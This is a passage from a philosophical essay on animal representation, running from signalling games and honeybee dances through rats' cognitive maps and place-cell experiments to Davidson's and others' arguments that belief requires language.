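But the second term, for signal B, is now larger. Successes in the south will therefore tend to strengthen B, and the two signals will gradually come to stand for different directions. Mathematicians have proved that, with two equally likely states, this kind of learning leads to one of the two perfect combinations with probability 1. If the sender had happened to make signal B in the first round, B would probably have become the signal for north.

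Whether a signal in such a game can be false depends on what we take its content to be. Skyrms identifies the content with the way the signal changes the probabilities of the states. If the sender makes a mistake one time in ten, signal A raises the probability of nectar in the north from 50 to 90 per cent. Even when the sender uses A by mistake, it remains true that nectar is in the north nine times out of ten when A occurs, so the signal hasn't misrepresented anything. Ryder and colleagues mention this as the standard objection to accounts like Skyrms's. On Millikan's account the mistaken signal is false, because responding to A has benefited receivers only when there was nectar in the north.

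### Telling reports from commands

The game so far doesn't determine whether A means "There is nectar in the north" or "Fly north". When both players use one of the perfect combinations, A occurs exactly when there is nectar in the north, and exactly when the receiver flies north. Lewis suggested asking who has a decision to make. The signal is a report if the receiver has to work out what to do in view of it, and a command if the sender has already worked this out.

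One can build this into the game by giving one player information the other lacks. Suppose half the time the receiver is too low on energy to fly and does better to stay and feed, but the sender can't tell when this is so. Or suppose the receiver always flies, but the sender uses A in two equally common situations, when there is nectar in the north and when hornets are coming from the south.

| Game | Chance of nectar in the north, given A | Chance that the receiver flies north, given A | Simpler reading of A |
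|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| The receiver may be low on energy | 100% | 50% | Report |
| The sender also uses A for hornets | 50% | 100% | Command |

These changes make one reading simpler but don't rule out the other. Someone could still say that A means "Fly north if you have the energy" in the second game and "There is nectar in the north or there are hornets in the south" in the third. But as the receiver's response depends more on its own circumstances, the command has to be longer, and it becomes more natural to treat the signal as a report.

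The displaced recruits are a real case of this. If Wang and colleagues are right, bees that had followed dances for the same feeder later flew towards it in several different directions, depending on where they started. The command that fits this behaviour is "Go to the place 384 metres from the hive at 60 degrees", rather than "Fly 384 metres at 60 degrees". A bee can obey that command from anywhere only if it has some information about where the place is, so even if the dance is a command, it must also have given the recruits the information a report would have given. This fits Millikan's view that the dance is both a command and a report.

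### Gasparri's three conditions

Many researchers now describe animal signals in terms borrowed from the study of linguistic meaning. Gasparri (2025), in *Animal metasemantics*, proposes three conditions for borrowing a term. It should be *epistemically fertile*, meaning that it helps describe or explain the signal in a way that a more neutral term would not, and doesn't encourage bad hypotheses. It should be *intensionally deep*, with strict and explicit conditions for applying it, so that researchers don't use it as a loose metaphor. And it should be *grammatically congruous*, meaning that the term as defined for animals should not give wrong results when applied to human language.

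Gasparri illustrates the conditions with "functional reference", a term that researchers introduced for the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. A signal has functional reference if animals produce it only in a particular context and others respond appropriately even when they can't see what caused it. Gasparri imagines a boy called Josh who says "School is boring" whenever, and only when, he is hungry. His parents have noticed this and make him food when they hear it. By this definition, Josh's words functionally refer to his hunger, although in English they mean that school is boring. The term therefore fails the third condition, and Gasparri argues that it does badly on the other two as well.

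Calling a waggle dance true or false seems useful. It lets us distinguish a recruit that finds no food because the feeder is gone from one that finds none because someone has moved the recruit. A neutral term such as "food-specific signal" doesn't mark this difference, though we could also mark it by explicitly stating the rule that maps dances to locations and where the food is.

Millikan defines a dance as true if and only if there is nectar in the place that the mapping rule assigns to it. This definition doesn't specify how far off a dance can be before it is false. A dance that is off by 30 degrees, for example, may still bring a recruit near enough to find the food by searching. Calling dances more or less accurate avoids the need for a cutoff.

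Congruity is the hardest condition to meet. If a signal is true whenever the condition that its receivers' success has depended on is present, then Josh's "School is boring" is true whenever he is hungry. Millikan can reply that the sentence gets its function from its long history among English speakers, not from how one family uses it. A further difficulty is that truth, in the study of language, is part of a system in which one can deny a sentence, join it to another with "or" and work out what follows from it. Some researchers who study monkey calls have suggested calling them "applicable" instead of true, but Gasparri objects that this works only if the new term can support the same operations. The dance supports hardly any of them. A bee can waggle at any angle, but no dance means that there is no nectar in the south-west, or that there is nectar in one of two places. The dance therefore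 meets the first condition, meets the second if we allow for degrees of accuracy, and meets the third only if "true" means no more than that a signal matches the world as it should.

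## Rats and mice: whether a map in the brain can be false

A displaced bee that sets a course for food it has never visited seems to combine what it learned from the dance with a memory of the landscape. Psychologists call a memory a *cognitive map* if it records where places are in relation to one another, and not only how to reach a goal from here. The term comes from Edward Tolman, who argued that rats in mazes learn more than which way to turn. Such a map could mislead a rat in a way a single habit could not, because a mistake about where one thing is would make every route that depends on it wrong.

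### Detours and shortcuts

In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats choose between a short, a medium and a long path to food. The short and medium paths joined before the food. Once the rats had learned to prefer shorter paths, the experimenters blocked the short one, either before or after the junction. A block after the junction closed the medium path too, and most rats then turned back and took the long one. A rat that simply fell back on its second choice would have taken the medium path wherever the block was.

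Tolman's better-known experiment, from 1946, tested whether rats would take a shortcut. Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a winding path to food. They then blocked this path and added 18 straight ones that fanned out from the platform like the rays of the sun. One of these led very close to where the food had been. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that 19 of the 53 rats that made a choice took that path, which is 36 per cent, when chance would have given about 8 per cent.

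Later researchers have mostly failed to repeat this. Duvelle and Grieves reviewed 13 studies with 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people, including the original, and found above-chance use of the shortcut in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent, the subjects preferred a path next to the blocked one, and in 26 per cent they had no clear preference. Critics have long suspected that Tolman's rats simply approached a lamp behind the food, but rats in later experiments didn't head for the lamp more often than chance. Nobody has satisfactorily explained why Tolman's rats did so well.

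The sunburst maze is weak evidence for or against a map. Even a reliable shortcut wouldn't require one, because a rat could estimate the direction of the food by adding up its movements during training, as a desert ant does. But Duvelle and Grieves point out that errors in such an estimate should have sent some rats down the neighbouring paths, which Tolman's rats chose less often than chance. A rat with a map might also fail to take the shortcut, because the new paths make the maze unfamiliar and the rat may be anxious or want to explore. In a virtual version for people, the group that took the shortcut most often was no better than the others at pointing to the goal.

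### Cells for places

Better evidence comes from the brain. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place. Neuroscientists call these *place cells*, and a cell's *place field* is the area the rat is in when the cell fires. *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality* (1994) adds that cells in a neighbouring region signal which way the animal is facing, and that information about its speed also reaches the hippocampus.

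One place cell gives only a rough position, but several together can narrow it down. Suppose that on a two-metre track, cell 1 fires between 60 and 120 centimetres from the start, cell 2 between 100 and 160, and cell 3 between 110 and 170. If cells 1 and 2 are firing and cell 3 is silent, the animal must be between 100 and 110 centimetres. Real cells' firing rises and falls gradually and varies from run to run, but an estimate can combine many cells.

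Place cells can also fire when the animal is somewhere else. When a rat rests, the cells for a route it has taken may fire in order, in a fraction of the time the journey took. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. While a rat is deciding where to go, the cells for the route ahead can fire in a similar sequence. The content of the firing plausibly depends on how the rest of the brain is using the cells at the time, because if a cell's firing always meant "I am here", every such sequence would be a string of errors. On this view, the same cell contributes to an estimate of position during a run and to the representation of a possible route during a pause.

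### Switching on the wrong place

These findings are correlations. A place cell might fire in the reward zone of a maze because the animal sees it, and the same sights might make the animal stop and lick whether or not the cell fires. To find out whether the cell's firing affects behavior, researchers have to change the firing while keeping what the animal sees the same.

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) activated place cells in mice. Each mouse ran with its head fixed while a virtual two-metre track moved past it. To get sugar water, it had to wait for three seconds in an unmarked stretch of the track and lick at least three times. A trial failed if the mouse licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the end wall. The mice succeeded on 61 per cent of trials before the researchers intervened.

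The researchers had altered neurons in the hippocampus so that they glowed when active and a laser could switch them on. In each session they first recorded about 600 neurons for 15 minutes and found, on average, 141 with place fields on the track. Then, for ten minutes, they activated one group of cells for one second whenever the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track. In some sessions these cells had fields in the reward zone, and in others near the start. As controls, they activated neurons that weren't place cells, and ran sessions with no stimulation.

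| Cells activated in the middle of the track | Sessions | Licking there | Time spent beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | 12 | Increased | Decreased |
| Start-zone place cells | 9 | No increase | Increased |
| Neurons that are not place cells | 10 | No increase | No significant change |
| None | 12 | No increase | No significant change |

Mice licked for sugar water in the wrong place when their reward-zone cells fired there, although they still saw the middle of the track. On average only about 15 of the targeted cells responded, and the more that responded, the more the licking increased. General excitement of the hippocampus can't explain this, because more neurons responded in the sessions that targeted other cells, but licking didn't increase.

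Robinson and colleagues conclude that place cells help to guide the mice. It is less certain that the mice took themselves to be in the reward zone, because stimulating the reward-zone cells might merely trigger licking, as a bell might. The effect of stimulating the start-zone cells is some evidence against this. It made mice run past the reward zone after the stimulation had ended, as one would expect if they had underestimated how far they had come. But activating place cells also suppressed other place cells, so the mice may simply have been lost, though that doesn't easily explain why only the reward-zone cells made them lick early.

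Early licking could also mean either that the mouse represents "I am in the reward zone", and is wrong about its position on a correct map, or that it represents "The reward is here", and its map is wrong. On later trials in the reward-cell sessions, mice began to slow down before the point where stimulation started, so they had apparently learned to expect something there. After these sessions they licked less in the real reward zone, and across the sessions with place-cell stimulation, place fields tended to shift towards the middle of the track. The stimulation may therefore have changed the map as well as the mouse's estimate of where it was.

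Other parts of the brain can also guide an animal to a goal. The title of *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* indicates that animals can take new routes to a fixed goal even when their hippocampus isn't working. Duvelle and Grieves describe a sunburst experiment in which rats took the shortcut less often than normal rats if their hippocampus was damaged before training, but not if it was damaged afterwards. The shortcut was next to the blocked path, so these rats may not have been inferring where the food was. Perhaps the hippocampus is sometimes needed to learn a layout but not to use it.

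### Three places and a shortcut

A set of cells that each stand for a place is a map only if something also represents how the places are related. In the bee's dance, by contrast, the relation between the angle and the duration doesn't represent anything.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2021), a reply to critics of a book with the same title, Nicholas Shea calls a representation *structural* if a relation between its parts represents a relation between the things those parts represent. For place cells, the relation would be firing together or in quick succession, and it would represent nearness. Cells for nearby places do fire close together in time, but the animal must also *exploit* this correspondence, meaning that some process in its brain must rely on it to carry out a task.

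Suppose a rat's nest is 3 metres from water, and the water is 4 metres from food. A straight passage of 5 metres also joins the food to the nest. The rat usually reaches the food by way of the water, and has used the passage only once, to run home. Call its cells for the three places n, w and f, and suppose that in replay the interval between two cells is 10 milliseconds for each metre between their places. The sequence n–w–f then takes

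30 + 40 = 70 milliseconds,

and the sequence n–f takes 50.

The intervals match the distances, but if nothing in the brain responds to them and the rat finds its food by smell, only a scientist recording with electrodes can use the match. On Shea's view, the intervals then represent nothing. If a mechanism instead runs both sequences, compares the times and sends the rat along the quicker route, the intervals do represent distances, because the match leads the rat to take the passage and save 2 metres.

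These sequences can also misrepresent distances. If an experimenter adds bends that lengthen the rat's walk through the passage from 7 metres to 9, the sequence n–f still takes 50 milliseconds. Cell n still fires at the nest and cell f at the food, so the error is in the represented relation between the two places. A rat that had only separate signals for places could not make this mistake.

In *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2021) compares three ways a rat's brain might find such routes. In the first, it keeps a list of pairs of places between which the rat has travelled, joins pairs into routes and counts the steps. In the second, it replays whole stretches and times them, as in the example. In the third, activity spreads from the cell for the starting place to every connected cell until it reaches the goal. Shea agrees that in the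 first system firing together doesn't represent nearness, even if pairs got onto the list because their cells fired together. The second system has structural representations, but only the third has something that works as a whole, as a map does. All three could send the rat down the same passage, so its choice of route doesn't show which system the rat has. And since all three rely on stretches the rat has already travelled, none of them would explain Tolman's shortcut, which also needs some record of directions.

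We don't yet know whether rats exploit these correspondences. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects that there is little evidence that replay causes rats to go where they do, and Shea accepts that the evidence isn't conclusive. Robinson and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question, because they activated cells for one part of the track without selectively altering the relations between cells for different places. Krakauer also thinks that only a model an animal can use offline should be called a representation, which would rule out the frog's snap signal. Shea replies that this confuses our best evidence for representations with what makes something a representation. Artiga (2026) argues more generally that, however we interpret the idea of exploiting a structural correspondence, it is unclear whether it can play the theoretical role philosophers have given it.

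### Do maps predicate?

If a rat does have a map, there is still the question of whether the map is true or false, as a sentence is, or only more or less accurate. One reason to think that maps can be true is that they may work like sentences. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi argued in 1999 that a green patch on a map predicates being wooded of a place, just as "The valley is wooded" does. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, sets out their theory before rejecting it. Each region of the map works like a name for a region of the world, and each colour works like a predicate. The green on a map is true if and only if

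- every place that a green region stands for is wooded, and
- no other place on the map is wooded.

The whole map is true if and only if this holds for all its colours.

Michael Rescorla, who also denied that bee dances have truth conditions, objects to the second clause. Saying that one valley is wooded does not imply that the next one isn't, but if a map uses green for woods, leaving a place white normally means that there are no woods there. Rescorla calls this the *Absence Intuition* in *Predication and cartographic representation* (2009), and concludes that putting a marker on a map is a different operation from attaching a predicate to a name. If so, a map on paper or in a rat's brain could be accurate or inaccurate without predicating anything of any place.

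Camp is less convinced by the Absence Intuition. If someone sketches the way to a party and marks a petrol station just before a turning, nobody concludes that the route has no others. A rat's map is probably more like this sketch than like a published map, since otherwise it would be false whenever there was food the rat hadn't discovered. But then a blank alone wouldn't mean that an arm is empty, and the rat would need some other way to distinguish an arm it has searched from one it has never entered.

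Camp has different reasons for denying that maps predicate. A predicate can combine with almost any subject, but a marker on a map can only place something somewhere. Maps also change differently from lists of sentences. Moving the marker for a well changes its represented distance from everything else on the map at once, while correcting one sentence about the well may leave others that contradict it. Camp still thinks a whole map can be true. It is true if the things it marks are arranged in some region of the world as the markers are on the map, in whatever spatial respects matter.

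Some things are hard to express in a map. Like the bee's dance, a map has no obvious way to show that food is in either one arm of a maze or the other. Camp suggests that a mapmaker could use stripes or flashing lights for "or". A rat's brain might do something similar with weak activity for both arms, but researchers would have to show that the rat treats this as "one or the other" and not as "a little food in each". An animal that worked out that food must be in one cup because it wasn't in the other, as some researchers think apes can, might therefore need more than a map. General claims are harder still, because a map can't show that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person in a particular place.

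### One landmark out of place

Suppose a rat's map shows its nest, some water, some food and a rock. The first three are in the right places, but the rock is marked 20 centimetres too far east.

| View | What is wrong | Whole map |
|---|---|---|
| The map predicates properties of places (Casati and Varzi) | It marks a rock where there is none, and none where there is one | False |
| The map is true as a whole or not at all (Camp) | The rock's position relative to the other three things | False, if exact distances matter |
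| The map is accurate or inaccurate without predicating (Rescorla) | The rock is 20 centimetres out | Slightly inaccurate |

The first two views differ on how much of the map is wrong. If we count markers, one in four is in the wrong place. If we count distances between pairs of things, three of the six involve the rock, so half of them are probably wrong. In general, a map of *m* things has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 such distances, and *m* − 1 of them involve any given thing. Misplacing one thing therefore affects 1/*m* of the markers and 2/*m* of the distances, which is twice the proportion.

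On the first view, the map would be equally false if it misplaced the rock by 2 metres instead of 20 centimetres. On Camp's view, whether it is false depends on which spatial relations matter. The map may be true if the rat only needs to know that the rock is between the nest and the food, but it is false if the rat has to squeeze between the rock and a wall. Camp accepts that we usually judge a map's truth relative to some purpose, and points out that we also judge long collections of sentences, such as books, for accuracy. But a rat may use one map for both purposes on the same afternoon, and it seems odd that the map should become false when the rat heads for the gap. It is simpler to say that the map puts the rock 20 centimetres too far east, which matters for only one of the journeys. This fits the view Schwartz and Fresco (2025) defend in *Mapping content*, that cognitive maps are non-conceptual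 and so unlike beliefs.

Camp's point about moving markers also suggests a way to test whether a rat has one inaccurate map or several mistaken memories of routes. An experimenter could let the rat discover the rock's true position on its way from the nest to the food, and then start it from the water. A rat with a map should go round the rock correctly the first time, while a rat with a separate memory of each route should make its old error again.

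Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, found something like this kind of general correction in the brain. They recorded from place cells in rats in a honeycomb-shaped maze. The cells' firing depended on which way the rat was heading, and the directions they favoured across the maze converged near the goal. When the experimenters moved the goal, the point of convergence moved towards its new location. We would expect this if the rats had moved a single marker on a map, though the evidence would be stronger if the change came before they had practised the new routes.

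## The dog at the tree: arguments that belief requires language

A rat whose map has one landmark out of place is slightly wrong about where something is, but a dog that barks up the wrong tree seems to be completely wrong, because a cat is either in a tree or it isn't. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described such a dog in the early 1970s. It chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last second the cat turns and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the cat turn, and stands with its paws against the oak, barking upwards. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak.

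Habit doesn't explain the barking well, since the dog may never have barked at that oak before. The dog also isn't responding to a cat it can see, because the oak is empty. If it had seen the cat turn, it would presumably have gone to the maple. If a person searched the wrong tree, we would also explain it by what they wanted and where they thought it was. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, gives this as the best case for animal beliefs. People and dogs are related and behave alike in many ways, so it would be odd if beliefs and desires explained what people do but not what dogs do.

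Malcolm held that the dog thinks the cat is in the tree but, unlike a person, cannot entertain the thought that the cat is in the tree. Donald Davidson, who discussed the story in 1982, argued that a creature without language has no beliefs.

### A belief we can't put into words

One argument against the dog's having a belief is that we can't say exactly what it believes. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, set it out roughly like this:

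1. We are justified in ascribing beliefs to an animal only if we are justified in ascribing some specific belief to it.
2. We are never justified in ascribing a specific belief to an animal.
3. So we are not justified in ascribing beliefs to animals.

Premise 1 is plausible because "The dog is barking because it has a belief" explains nothing until we add what the belief is. In support of premise 2, Davidson pointed out that the oak might also be the oldest tree in sight, and asked whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat is in the oak and deny that it is in the oldest tree, just as Farah denied that her homework was due on the first day of spring. Davidson thought that if a creature can't speak, we would never have enough evidence to distinguish between such similar beliefs.

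Dogs can show some distinctions of this kind, though. Fellows, in *Animal Belief*, agrees with Davidson that dogs have no beliefs, but imagines coming home to a dark house and having his dog rush at him, growling. When he turns on the light, the growls turn to whimpers. It is natural to say that the dog hadn't realised this was its master. The dog responds to the same man differently depending on how he appears, which is at least roughly like Farah's mistake. It is much harder to think of behaviour that would show a dog distinguishing "the oak" from "the oldest tree in sight".

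Stich finds that even single words cause problems when we describe a dog's beliefs. Fido sees his master bury a meaty bone and later digs in the right spot. We want to say that he believes there is a bone there. But Fido has no idea where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and he couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one convincingly coated in soya protein. We would hesitate to ascribe beliefs about bones to a person who was incurably ignorant of all this. The words "meat", "yard" and "bury" raise the same difficulty.

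The philosopher David Armstrong had suggested that we speak loosely in such cases. When we say that Fido believes there is a bone in the yard, we mean that he has some belief, in canine concepts, that refers to the same things as our words. Animal psychologists might one day discover its exact content. Stich imagines that they compile a full list of the shapes, textures and chemicals that make Fido treat something as a bone. The list still wouldn't give us a sentence that states his belief, because nobody could believe that an object with those chemicals was in front of them without knowing some chemistry.

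Stich calls the question of whether Fido has beliefs moot, and ends with his young son's answer to it: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." In Stich's view, our ordinary concept of belief combines two conditions: the state plays a certain role in producing behaviour, and we can say what its content is. Fido's states meet only the first, and the concept doesn't settle whether that is enough. Stich argues that failing the second doesn't rule out belief, because a scientist of the distant future might hold a theory so unlike ours that we couldn't state it, and it would be perverse to say that this scientist had no beliefs.

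He also holds that there is no obvious way to give a belief a truth value if we can't state its content. This seems too strong. Malcolm's oak is empty, so the dog is wrong whether it thinks that the cat it was chasing is up there, that some cat is, or that something small and furry is. These candidates differ only in less ordinary cases. If there were a squirrel in the oak, only the last would be true, and if there were a different cat, only the first would be false. An experimenter might narrow them down by letting the dog find each animal and seeing whether it kept searching. We would then learn when the dog's state is true, but not how the dog thinks of the cat.

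Stich's list of properties could not give the truth condition by itself, because the plastic bone fits the list too. This is the disjunction problem again, and the earlier answers apply here. We could appeal to how chewing bones has benefited dogs, or to what Fido needs to find for his digging to succeed, and neither answer requires a sentence that Fido would accept.

Starzak and Newen add that our words often fit human beliefs badly too. Little Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy has no idea that the teacher is Mexican, but the report still explains why he is crying. Beck (2019) compares putting an animal's thought into words to describing the Mona Lisa. A description can get closer but never reproduce it exactly. This is because animals' thoughts have a different structure from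 our sentences, not because animals think in pictures. If so, "The cat is up the oak" may be a fair approximation of the real content of the dog's belief.

### Endless other beliefs

Davidson had a second reason for doubting that the dog has a belief about a cat.

1. A belief is about cats only if the believer has a great many other beliefs about cats and related things, most of them true.
2. Without speech, there could not be adequate grounds for crediting a dog with all these beliefs.
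3. So we are not justified in saying that the dog has a belief about a cat.

To support the first premise, Davidson asked whether some of the ancients really believed that the earth was flat. Our earth is one of several large, cool bodies that circle a hot star, so someone who believes none of this may not be thinking about *this* earth. As he put it, "too much mistake simply blurs the focus". Stich thinks that agreement with our beliefs matters, not truth, because a subject who lacked most of our beliefs would be as hard to describe as one whose beliefs were false.

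Fellows applies the argument to a bone-shaped piece of plastic on the lawn. Fido's owner takes it for a bone, looks closer and gives up the belief. Fido rushes up, bites it, drops it and walks away. Fellows denies that they started with the same belief, because the owner's belief depended on a network of others, including beliefs about plastic and calcium. It isn't clear that Fido, on biting the plastic, came to believe that it wasn't made of calcium.

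Presumably not, but he may have expected to chew something that tasted of meat, and found that it didn't. The philosopher George Graham makes a similar point about the dog at the tree, which may think of trees in its own way without any beliefs about soil or leaves. Fellows replies that this assumes what Graham has to prove. The first premise also needs support, because no two people have all the same background beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains that critics have objected that on so strict a view, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. If a less strict view requires only *enough* related beliefs, someone has to say how many.

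A dog could have some of them. If it keeps barking at the oak after the cat is out of sight, it seems to treat the cat as something that still exists. It may also expect cats to climb and to come down again. Starzak and Newen think there is no sharp line between a network rich enough for belief and one that is too poor. They suggest measuring how flexibly an animal uses what it has registered, and call a state more *belief-like* the more different actions it can contribute to. One person who knows that the sun is shining may go to the beach for a tan, while another may stay home for fear of skin cancer. The piping plover is far less flexible. It learns which people are dangerous to its nest, but when it identifies a threat nearby, it always pretends to have a broken wing to lead the intruder away.

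Hurley likewise argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that animals can act for reasons bound to particular contexts. A dog might reason well about where prey has gone but be unable to use that information for anything else. Its beliefs would then be unlike ours, but it isn't clear why that would stop them from being false.

### Belief and the concept of belief

Davidson himself relied most on another argument. It would rule out animal beliefs of every kind, however well our words fitted them.

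1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.
3. Dogs have no language.
4. So dogs have no beliefs.

Davidson used "the concept of belief" to mean a grasp of the difference between what one takes to be so and what is so, which is why he also spoke of the concept of objective truth. In 1982 he defended premise 1 by appealing to surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you find the pocket empty. Davidson thought that if you are surprised, you must notice a contrast between what you believed and what you found, and so you have a belief about your earlier belief. Someone who had no view about the pocket would not be surprised to find it empty.

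The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a simpler explanation of surprise. The brain might contain a mechanism that detects when two contents conflict, such as that there is a coin in the pocket and that there is no coin in the pocket. The mechanism then widens the eyes, directs attention to the pocket and releases chemicals that increase alertness. To be surprised is to be aware of these changes. The mechanism doesn't have to represent either content as something that one believes. If the cat yowled from the maple, a mechanism like this could make the dog turn round without the dog thinking that it had been mistaken.

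Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, attacks the argument from the other side. Infants and monkeys look longer when something unexpected appears, for example when a screen drops and reveals one toy where there should be two. Roskies takes this to be surprise. If surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, then creatures without language have that concept and premise 2 is false. One could reply that looking longer needs only the mechanism that Carruthers describes. But that reply is no use to Davidson, because if surprise needs only this mechanism, it gives no support to premise 1. (According to Couto (2022), Davidson seems to have dropped the appeal to surprise in later papers.)

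Davidson also defended premise 1 by claiming that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. Tyler Burge thought this asked too much, although he too denied that simply registering the world amounts to perceiving it. Burge argues that Davidson confuses being in a state with representing the conditions for being in it. A belief must be capable of being false, but it doesn't follow that the believer must have the idea of falsity. Similarly, a creature needs oxygen to breathe, but it can breathe without knowing anything about oxygen.

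A defender of Davidson could say that belief differs from breathing because it involves a standard of correctness. Couto explains this by distinguishing following a rule from merely behaving in accordance with one. A heat-seeking missile responds differently to hot and cold things, but it has no reason for turning. On this view, a creature must be able to recognise that it might have got things wrong in order to act for a reason. Davidson compared toilet-training a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. Both change what happens, but neither the dog nor the bathtub learns that the old way was incorrect.

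That seems right about the training, but it assumes that a standard can apply to a creature only if the creature grasps it. Teleosemanticists reject this assumption. A hoverfly that chases a pebble falls short of a standard it knows nothing about. Someone may doubt that such a standard is the right kind for belief, but they would need an argument, and Davidson's remark about understanding mistakes only restates premise 1.

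### Two creatures and a common object

Davidson's defence of premise 2 depends on *triangulation*, in which two creatures respond to a common object and to each other's responses to it. Suppose a child says "cat" when a cat comes in. The teacher responds to both the cat and the word by smiling or correcting the child, and the child responds to both the cat and the teacher. Davidson used triangulation for two purposes.

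One role of the teacher, in Davidson's view, is to settle what the child's thought is about. The cat, the light it reflects and the image on the child's retina all help cause the child to say "cat". Nothing about the child alone makes the thought about the cat rather than the image. But the cat fixes the content because the teacher and child both respond to it, whereas the teacher never encounters the image on the child's retina.

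The triangle is also supposed to give its members the idea of error. Murphy's *Donald Davidson*, a set of teaching notes, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream when they see a lion. Each comes to respond to the other's scream as it would to a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey treats a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other now has an example of a wrong response and might develop a way of reacting to such responses. A lone monkey could suffer for the same error but, according to Davidson, could not think that it had made a mistake.

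This argument seems to have several problems. When two monkeys respond differently, the encounter with the lion, rather than their disagreement, shows which of them is mistaken. A lone monkey could have the same encounter and survive it. Roskies objects that comparing responses can't create the idea of an external world, because a creature must already treat its partner as part of that world to make the comparison. The triangle also doesn't obviously require speech. A dancing honeybee and its recruits respond to one another and to the same flowers, although no bee corrects another's false dance.

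Davidson would answer that one must ascribe beliefs to one's partner, and that this requires language because only speech could justify ascribing them. Robert Lurz points out that the last step confuses ascribing a belief with being justified in ascribing it. People ascribe beliefs to dogs all the time, whether or not they are justified. If people can do this on the evidence of behaviour, it is hard to see why an animal couldn't do the same to another animal, even on poor grounds.

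Davidson's triangle is also not the only candidate for fixing content. On Millikan's theory, a frog's snap signal gets its content from evolutionary history rather than from interaction with another creature. Davidson himself saw that his case was incomplete. He claimed that the idea of truth can come only from comparing one's beliefs with other people's, but Couto quotes him as admitting, "I confess I do not know how to show this". He added that he could not see how else anyone might arrive at the idea.

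### Roskies on three meanings of one phrase

Roskies thinks the main argument seems convincing because "the concept of belief" changes meaning between premises 1 and 2. The phrase might mean the understanding that psychologists test for when they ask whether a child knows that someone else has a false belief. It might mean only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Or it might mean something in between, the ability to ascribe mental states to others. Roskies divides this ability in two, because ascribing seeing or knowing is less demanding than ascribing beliefs as such.

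| What "the concept of belief" means | Premise 1: belief requires it | Premise 2: it requires language |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others may have false beliefs | False, if children lack it until about four | False, if infants have it before they speak |
| Ascribing beliefs as such to others | Davidson gives no argument for this | Possibly true |
| Ascribing states such as seeing to others | Possibly true | False, since some apes seem to do it |
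| Appreciating that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Plausible | False, since infants and monkeys seem to do this |

In the top row, which premise fails depends on the evidence. Psychologists have usually found that children don't understand false belief until about the age of four, but a three-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has a belief, so premise 1 fails. Newer studies suggest that infants understand false belief much earlier. If those studies are right, children can have the concept without language, and premise 2 fails. Premise 1 is most plausible in the bottom row, and premise 2 is most plausible nearer the top. Anyone who takes each premise in its most plausible sense will accept both, but the argument is then invalid because the premises are about different concepts.

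This diagnosis is persuasive, though Roskies is rather generous to infants in the bottom row. She says that a child without language could form an image of what is behind the screen, compare it with the scene and give priority to what it sees. A child that did this would correct its expectation, but it might have no idea that expectations can be wrong. Davidson could therefore insist on more than this comparison, but he would then have to show that belief requires more, and premise 1 would lose much of its plausibility.

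### Fellows and what might have been

Fellows also thinks Davidson doesn't adequately support his premises, but tries to reach the same conclusion with a different argument. *Animal Belief* (2000) argues that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and changes in its beliefs from changes in the world. It claims that these abilities require counterfactual thought and stable beliefs, which both require language. The conference version gives the reasoning in more detail.

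1. To have a belief about bones, a creature must have the concept of a bone.
2. To have this concept, it must know which merely possible objects would count as bones.
3. This takes counterfactual thought, which requires the concept of truth.
4. A creature with the concept of truth also has the concept of belief.
5. The concept of belief requires language.

For step 2, Fellows imagines a world in which all red things are round and all round things are red. "Red" and "round" would apply to the same objects but would still be different concepts, because something *could* be red and square. For step 3, he borrows Frank Ramsey's account of how we decide whether B would be so if A were. We add A to our beliefs, change them as little as possible to keep them consistent, and see whether B follows. Fellows concludes that only a creature with the concept of truth can do this, since we define consistency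 in terms of truth.

The example of the red and round things is a good one, but a dog could distinguish the two properties without language. If someone trained it in that world to fetch red balls, and then offered it a red cube and a green ball, its choice would be evidence of which property it had been responding to. The dog need not have thought about possible objects beforehand. Step 3 seems to make the mistake that Burge found in Davidson. If a creature's beliefs adjust to one another when they conflict, they stay consistent, but it doesn't follow that the creature has the concept of consistency.

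More interestingly, Fellows argues that language makes it possible to tell a change in the world from one's own mistake. Suppose the dog at the oak now sees the cat in the maple. Either the cat has moved, or it was in the maple all along and the dog was wrong. A dog that merely replaced "cat in the oak" with "cat in the maple" would not distinguish these cases. Fellows thinks language users can because sentences have fairly stable meanings, which let speakers check their beliefs against other people's and against the world. But memory might also help a dog make this distinction. If the dog had watched the cat jump from the oak to the maple, it would have no reason to doubt its first guess. If it found that the cat had been in the maple from the start, it would have reason to check both trees next time. A dog that reliably behaved differently in these two cases would be treating a change in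 the world differently from a mistake of its own.

### Impossible, or only impossible to confirm?

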